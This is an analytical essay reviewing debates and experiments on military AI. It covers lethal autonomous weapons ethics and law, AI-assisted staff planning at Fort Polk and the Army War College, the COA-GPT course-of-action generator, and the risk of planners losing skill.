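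They propose continuing to check the system against conditions on the ground. They admit that this uses up some of the time the software saves, and that commanders in a hurry will want to skip it. But unlike approval, checking can happen after the two minutes are up. A patrol or a separate sensor could examine the wreckage that afternoon and find the tractors. That would be too late for anyone in them, but it might prevent the next 20 mistakes.

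Annett and Giordano are less convincing on the rules. They say that Directive 3000.09 mandates human involvement in all operational engagements, which is stronger than the directive's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". They may mean only that people design, authorise and monitor every system, but Hill and Gerras could accept human design and authorisation and still let the machine choose whom to kill. Annett and Giordano leave open how far people can and should stay involved as autonomy grows.

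### Bailey's moral objection

Mark Bailey does not think a faster or more accurate machine would settle the matter. He told Army Mad Scientist that it is wrong for a machine to decide whether a person lives or dies. Drawing on Kant, he argues that human beings have value in themselves, and that a machine that cannot appreciate that value cannot respect it. He also thinks the psychological burden of killing sometimes restrains soldiers from brutality, and a machine probably wouldn't feel that burden. He adds that he is not a combat veteran and has not experienced this himself.

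Hill and Gerras dispute the claim about behaviour. They suggest that an AI designed to weigh the risk to human life might choose more compassionately than a person using an AI that only gives advice. They cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which people saw job applicants as less human, and less capable of complex thoughts and emotions, after learning that an algorithm had selected them. If soldiers react to targets in the same way, a person who approves a machine's list may not feel much of the restraint that Bailey wants to preserve. But hiring is very different from war, and the finding is also a reason to have people find targets themselves. The finding does not affect the argument from dignity, which would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

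Bailey's objection applies less to automated weapons, such as a gun that fires at anything in a commander's box, because the commander has made the decision. Setting limits in advance is similar, but less so as the limits become more careful. If the commander orders the gun to fire only at military vehicles in the box, the gun has to identify them, and by Bailey's definition it starts to look autonomous. Yet it might kill fewer bystanders than the gun that fires at everything. Bailey could answer that a commander should use the simpler gun only where there are no bystanders. That is sound advice, but it rules out using the gun in most cities.

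He does not expect moral arguments to stop the race. Other countries may weigh the risks differently, and he thinks they will probably put AI into dangerous systems whatever the United States does. He would like a treaty similar to those on nuclear weapons, but AI is harder to restrict than uranium because anyone with enough money can rent computers and train a model. Governments might be able to control advanced chips or large data centres instead. He called himself "a little pessimistic" about the prospects.

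### Law, policy and usable rules

Michael Meier reviewed proposed new weapons for the Army to see whether they complied with international law, and Shawn Steene's work at the Pentagon included policy on autonomous weapons. According to the notes to The Convergence's *The Policy and Law of Lethal Autonomy* (2021), they said that autonomous weapons are not specifically prohibited but must be able to tell proper targets from non-combatants, keep attacks proportionate, and take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

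These requirements apply whether or not a person approves each shot. In the example, drones that hit 20 other objects for every five targets would be very hard to defend, even if an operator had a veto. Meier and Steene also said operators and supervisors would be legally responsible. That seems harsh on an operator who had time to look at six alerts and would have to answer for 24 strikes they never examined. A fair rule would put more responsibility on whoever gave one person 30 alerts.

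Steene and Meier answer the speed argument by pointing out that Pentagon directives on autonomy are deliberately not "threat informed". The directives do not depend on what rivals build, because otherwise each country could use the others' low standards as a reason to lower its own. The policy is admirable, but the United States may abandon it if it is losing a war. According to the congressional primer quoted by Army Mad Scientist, some senior leaders have said that the country may be compelled to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

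Meier and Steene expected that the first lethal autonomous systems would have to perform far better than a human. They thought the military might revisit that standard as trust grew, perhaps with a younger generation. Trust is a bad reason to lower the standard, and a good record in combat would be a better one.

The blog returned to the wider subject in post 106, "Man-Machine Rules", which proposes rules for relations between people and machines, and in James Mancillas's post 198, "Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Military Operations". Any such rule works on a real weapon only if an engineer can build it in and a tester can detect when the weapon breaks it. "Humans must stay in control" fails both tests, because Keeley, Piekarski and Annett could all endorse it and build different machines. An invented rule that would pass both is that one operator may handle at most six alerts in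 two minutes, and the weapon must hold fire on any alert the operator has not checked. In the tank park, that rule would let about 23 real targets escape, and a commander should know that before agreeing to it.

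## What should AI do for a commander and staff?

Most military work does not involve firing a weapon. On 10 October, probably in 2018, the initiative asked the public how AI might change the battlefield as a whole. Army Mad Scientist accepted that lethal autonomy deserved attention, but held that AI's possible uses were "much broader and farther reaching". (The year can't be earlier, because people sent in ideas through the blog, which did not yet exist in October 2017.)

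About 115 people from military units, government agencies, technology companies and universities replied. The staff divided the results into lessons for the whole battlefield and ideas for coming Army wargames on intelligence gathering, logistics, and command and control. The broad message was that AI would let armies fight at machine speed and disrupt routines that suit people.

These 115 people followed an Army blog about the future or saw the request on social media, and chose to write in. A group like that can suggest ideas the staff had missed, but it can't show how many soldiers or experts would agree with any of them.

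Much of the later writing concerns decision aids, software that sorts information, forecasts or proposes options while a person remains responsible for the choice. Titles on the blog suggest two roles for them. "The Guy Behind the Guy: AI as the Indispensable Marshal" (post 122, by Brady Moore and Chris Sauceda) seems to describe a chief of staff. "AI Enhancing EI in War" (post 111, by Major Vincent Dueñas) seems to describe an aid to the commander's own judgment.

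Post 512, "Hybrid Intelligence", is about pairing a person with an AI. In the podcast version, The Convergence's *Hybrid Intelligence* (2024), Billy Barry and Lieutenant Colonel Blair Wilcox of the Army War College discussed using an "AI Study Buddy" called TIM to pass one of the college's classes. The same month, War Room (2024) described an AI adviser the college had tried in a seminar. Its designers meant it to adapt to its users and ask them good questions, and the article called it "a partner, not a tool". Passing a class shows that a person and an AI can do the coursework together, but not whether the person learned more or less than he would have alone. By contrast, one speaker on The Convergence in March 2025 saw no use for generative AI in anything, because it was not "valid and reliable".

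### Pan's case for faster planning

Jonathan Pan is a former infantry officer who runs Exia Labs, which makes planning software for the Army. In The Convergence's *Data to Dominance* (2025), he discusses the military decision-making process, a seven-step method for turning an order from above into orders for the units below. Its main product is a course of action, or one possible plan for the mission. Pan thinks brigades and smaller units find the process hardest because their staffs are smaller and more junior than those higher up, and the Army keeps cutting those staffs.

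Pan had attended two brigade staff exercises, which typically took four days. Officers spent most of the first day on mission analysis, reading the order and working out what it required of them. He said his product could draft the mission analysis briefing in 15 minutes.

Comparing 15 minutes with a day overstates the product's advantage. Pan acknowledged that the exercises were also meant to train the staff, who would work faster once they had learned the method. He also said that mission analysis exists partly to give the staff a common understanding of the problem. The officers would still have to read the draft and argue about it.

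He is more persuasive when he explains why he now thinks his company was wrong to start by trying to automate everything, including the courses of action. He would not trust his unit's lives to a plan he didn't understand, and he assumes other officers wouldn't either. The software now stops for a person's approval at each step and shows where its figures came from, down to the page of the field manual.

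Some of the delay comes from gathering information rather than from thinking. Pan described units that report their supplies in incompatible spreadsheets, and battalion commanders who drive to another command post for information because the radios have failed. A faster planning tool would not help much if its fuel figures were a day old.

Benjamin Jensen would use AI to shrink staffs, going further than Pan, who wants it to help small staffs cope. In American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), he argued that headquarters still resemble Napoleon's and have grown so large that coordination suffers. He wants AI agents, which carry out a series of tasks towards a goal, to take over routine staff work so that command posts can be smaller and harder to destroy.

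### From raw reports to a chosen plan

Suppose a brigade has orders to stop an enemy from crossing a river with two bridges, and forty reports arrive overnight. The division of labor below follows Pan's advice to give software the routine steps, and it leaves people to devise the plans.

| Step | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the reports | Groups them by time and place, and flags trucks moving towards the north bridge | Check whether two sightings are of the same trucks, and send a drone to look again |
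| Analyze the mission | Lists the tasks, limits and deadlines in the division's order | Compare the list with the order and look for anything missing |
| Study the ground | Lists places where a reserve could hide within reach of both bridges | Pick the best one |
| Devise courses of action | Nothing | Sketch two: split the force between the bridges, or guard both lightly and keep a strong reserve |
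| Test them | Estimates travel times and suggests awkward questions | Answer the questions and recheck the estimates |
| Choose | Nothing | The commander picks the reserve plan and accepts its risks |
| Write the order | Turns the spoken plan into the standard format | Check every unit, place and time |

The commander makes the choice, but that choice depends on the earlier steps. Suppose the enemy needs an hour to cross the north bridge in strength. The AI estimates that the reserve can get there in 45 minutes, but the drive takes 90. If nobody rechecks the estimate, the commander will reasonably choose the reserve plan, and the reserve will arrive half an hour late.

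The line between routine work and judgment is therefore less clear than the table suggests, and it also shifts. *Fighting with Data* (2026), from the Army War College Press, argues that AI-enabled command systems redistribute thinking between people and machines rather than just speeding up the old process. It lists generating "candidate explanations" among the jobs that pass to the machine. That job involves judgment, since explaining why the trucks are heading north means guessing what the enemy intends.

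### Three orders at Fort Polk

The 45-minute error is fictional, but a real staff found similar errors. Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie (2026) described in *Artificial Staff, Human Command* how their brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The staff produced three complete brigade orders in about 23 hours each. By an Army rule of thumb, a headquarters should use no more than a third of the available time and leave the rest to its subordinate units, so a plan that takes 23 hours to produce suits an operation at least 69 hours away.

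The AI extracted tasks from the division's order, drafted the mission analysis, and updated timelines and other documents when the plan changed. It also supplied hard questions for a planning meeting, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. The three captains thought its most important job was writing up a plan that an officer had spoken aloud. The officer talked at a map for 20 minutes while a transcription tool recorded him, and half an hour later the staff had a first draft of the order.

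The captains kept the AI out of one step, developing the courses of action, which the plans officer did by hand with the commander and the operations officer. The captains called this the most important finding of the exercise, but it was a choice they had made, and they didn't test it by asking the AI for a plan to compare with their own.

In their Modern War Institute article, the captains list the errors that the section chiefs caught: wrong unit names, inverted phase lines, invented control measures (the lines and points on a map that coordinate units), and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. They don't say how many errors the section chiefs missed. No second staff planned the same operations without AI, so the claim that 23 hours is much faster than most brigades manage rests on the captains' experience. They say the real gain was time for the commander and staff to think,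 but they didn't measure how much time that was or whether it improved the plans. The network connection was also good throughout, which they don't expect in a war.

One test at the Army's Command and General Staff College did include a comparison. According to Small Wars Journal, a staff of 14 students carried out mission analysis in the usual way, while two students did it with a set of specialized AI agents. The experimenters concluded that AI sped up the work, particularly where it involved a lot of text, and made up for expertise the pair lacked. People still had to check the results for realism, handle the graphics and make the final judgments. The test supports Pan on mission analysis, though it used students in a classroom rather than a tired brigade staff.

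### Who should think first?

Pan and the captains like to start mission analysis from a machine's draft. Wilcox, who passed a class with TIM, now warns against letting the machine go first. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) draws on two games at the Army War College in July 2025.

In the 18 July game, the organizers at first discouraged a team of officers from using AI. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked for a plan from Donovan, a Scale AI system running the language model GPT-4o. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. The players noticed this half an hour into the game, and one still said, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay. Wilcox and Metcalf blame anchoring, in which a first suggestion limits what people consider next, and automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine.

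This is a believable account of one team, but it does not show how often such teams go wrong or whether AI was the cause. A confident colonel with a bad plan might have anchored the players just as firmly. To test this, the college could give the same flawed plan to several teams and tell half of them that an officer wrote it.

In the other game, on 1 July, trainee strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor the AI mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason abductively, by which they mean drawing inferences about a situation that has no precedent. This is a strange example, because the students missed Taiwan too, and the connection between China and Taiwan has ample precedent. The game is better evidence that an AI given a narrow question may not look beyond it.

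Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential", and it comes from one afternoon with GPT-4o, a model that was already old when they published. In April 2026, Small Wars Journal reported that four AI systems had passed the War College's capstone exam. Passing an exam is different from running a campaign, but Wilcox and Metcalf's evidence is too limited to establish what AI will never be able to do.

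Their practical advice still holds despite this objection. They want planners to think about a problem before giving it to an AI, and to stop using the AI whenever they no longer understand the plan. This matters more at some steps than at others. An officer can catch a false task on the AI's list by checking the division's order, but can catch a missing task only by rereading the whole order, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

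The staff and the AI could also each plan before seeing the other's work. A reply to a listener's comment under War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems* (2026), a podcast with Wilcox and Metcalf, mentions an international fellow at the college who had AI agents plan alongside a human team. The two results were broadly similar but differed in emphasis and varied greatly in detail. Planning separately avoids anchoring and might catch omissions, but it saves no time because the people still do all of their own work.

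### COA-GPT

The Army Research Laboratory is testing AI on the step that the captains reserved for people. Its COA-GPT software uses a language model to generate courses of action. Goecks and Waytowich (*COA-GPT*, 2024) tested an early version in a military adaptation of the computer game StarCraft II, where 16 friendly units had to cross a river and defeat 17 enemy units. The software produced a plan within seconds from the mission, the terrain and the positions of both sides. For each version of the software, the researchers generated five plans and simulated each ten times.

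The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4 percent below a human expert on average. The comparison favored the expert in one way, because the expert could redirect units throughout the battle while COA-GPT gave each unit a single order at the start. But the enemy was easy to plan against, since most of its units defended fixed positions. The human feedback that improved the plans consisted of two instructions the researchers had written in advance, so the test did not show how well a commander and the software would work together.

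COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the expert or the other AI systems did, and the scoring partly hid this. A side gained ten points for each enemy unit it destroyed and lost ten for each of its own units destroyed. Destroying three more enemy units while losing three more friendly ones would therefore leave the score unchanged, though few commanders would consider the two outcomes equal. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, criticized COA-GPT and warned against relying too much on metrics. Pan makes the related complaint that the Army has no objective standard for a good course of action. He would build one from the records of its training centers, with people as the first judges.

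In July 2026 the Army took COA-GPT to Fort Irwin, California, for Project Convergence Capstone 6, its largest experiment. Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) came out on 24 July, with five days of the event left. Leaders could now show the software what they wanted by drawing on a shared map. The laboratory said the software could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but it reported no results on speed, the quality of the plans or the errors that soldiers caught. "Seconds" can only refer to the time the software takes to generate options, and doesn't include the time a commander spends choosing between them.

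Breaking Defense (2026) reported that AI tools outdid human planners in an Air Force experiment. The colonel in charge, Ohlund, said his team saw no hallucinations (plausible falsehoods). He cautioned that the organizers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and one hour to solve them. AI may well help most when people are rushed and the problem is unfamiliar, but that is also when they are least able to tell a good plan from a bad one.

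### The Autonomy Dial

Planners who use AI every day may also get worse at planning without it. This is the theme of *The Autonomy Dial*, a browser game that three computer science students at Notre Dame and an Air Force officer entered in the initiative's 2025–26 multimedia contest. According to Small Wars Journal, the contest drew 29 entries on how the Army could keep an advantage when enemies counter each new weapon within weeks.

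*The Autonomy Dial*, by Hernandez, Sousa Pereira and colleagues, casts the player as an intelligence analyst with an AI tool called ARTEMIS. The player chooses one of four settings before each of five scenarios, which are spread over an eight-month deployment. On "Manual", the player works from raw data. On "Human-Led", ARTEMIS organizes the data and the player analyzes it. On "AI-Led", ARTEMIS analyzes the data and makes recommendations, which the player approves. On "Full AI", ARTEMIS handles everything while the player supervises. The player tries to maximize mission output and the commander's approval. The game reveals a third score, "cognitive readiness", only at the end, with a chart of how it changed over the deployment.

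The design is clever because a real analyst would be in much the same position as the player. Commanders see an analyst's output, but a fading skill goes unnoticed until the network goes down. The game illustrates skill loss but does not measure it. The designers decided how the readiness score responds to the dial, and a player who finishes with a low score is no worse at analysis than before. Hernandez and colleagues recommend AI whose autonomy the operator can adjust, mental fitness built into the system, and preparation for when the technology fails. Lajeunesse and colleagues also tell brigades to rehearse planning without their tools. Pfaff adds a reason not to wait: lost cognitive skills may be too difficult to regain by the time a force needs them.

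None of the experiments tested whether planners' skills fade when they use AI, and a 23-hour planning cycle or a short wargame is too brief for that to happen. The Army could measure the effect by testing two groups of planners without AI, giving one group AI for six months, and then testing both again without it. Judges who don't know which group wrote each plan should score each skill separately, because forgetting how to format an order matters much less than losing the ability to tell that a drive planned for 45 minutes will take 90.
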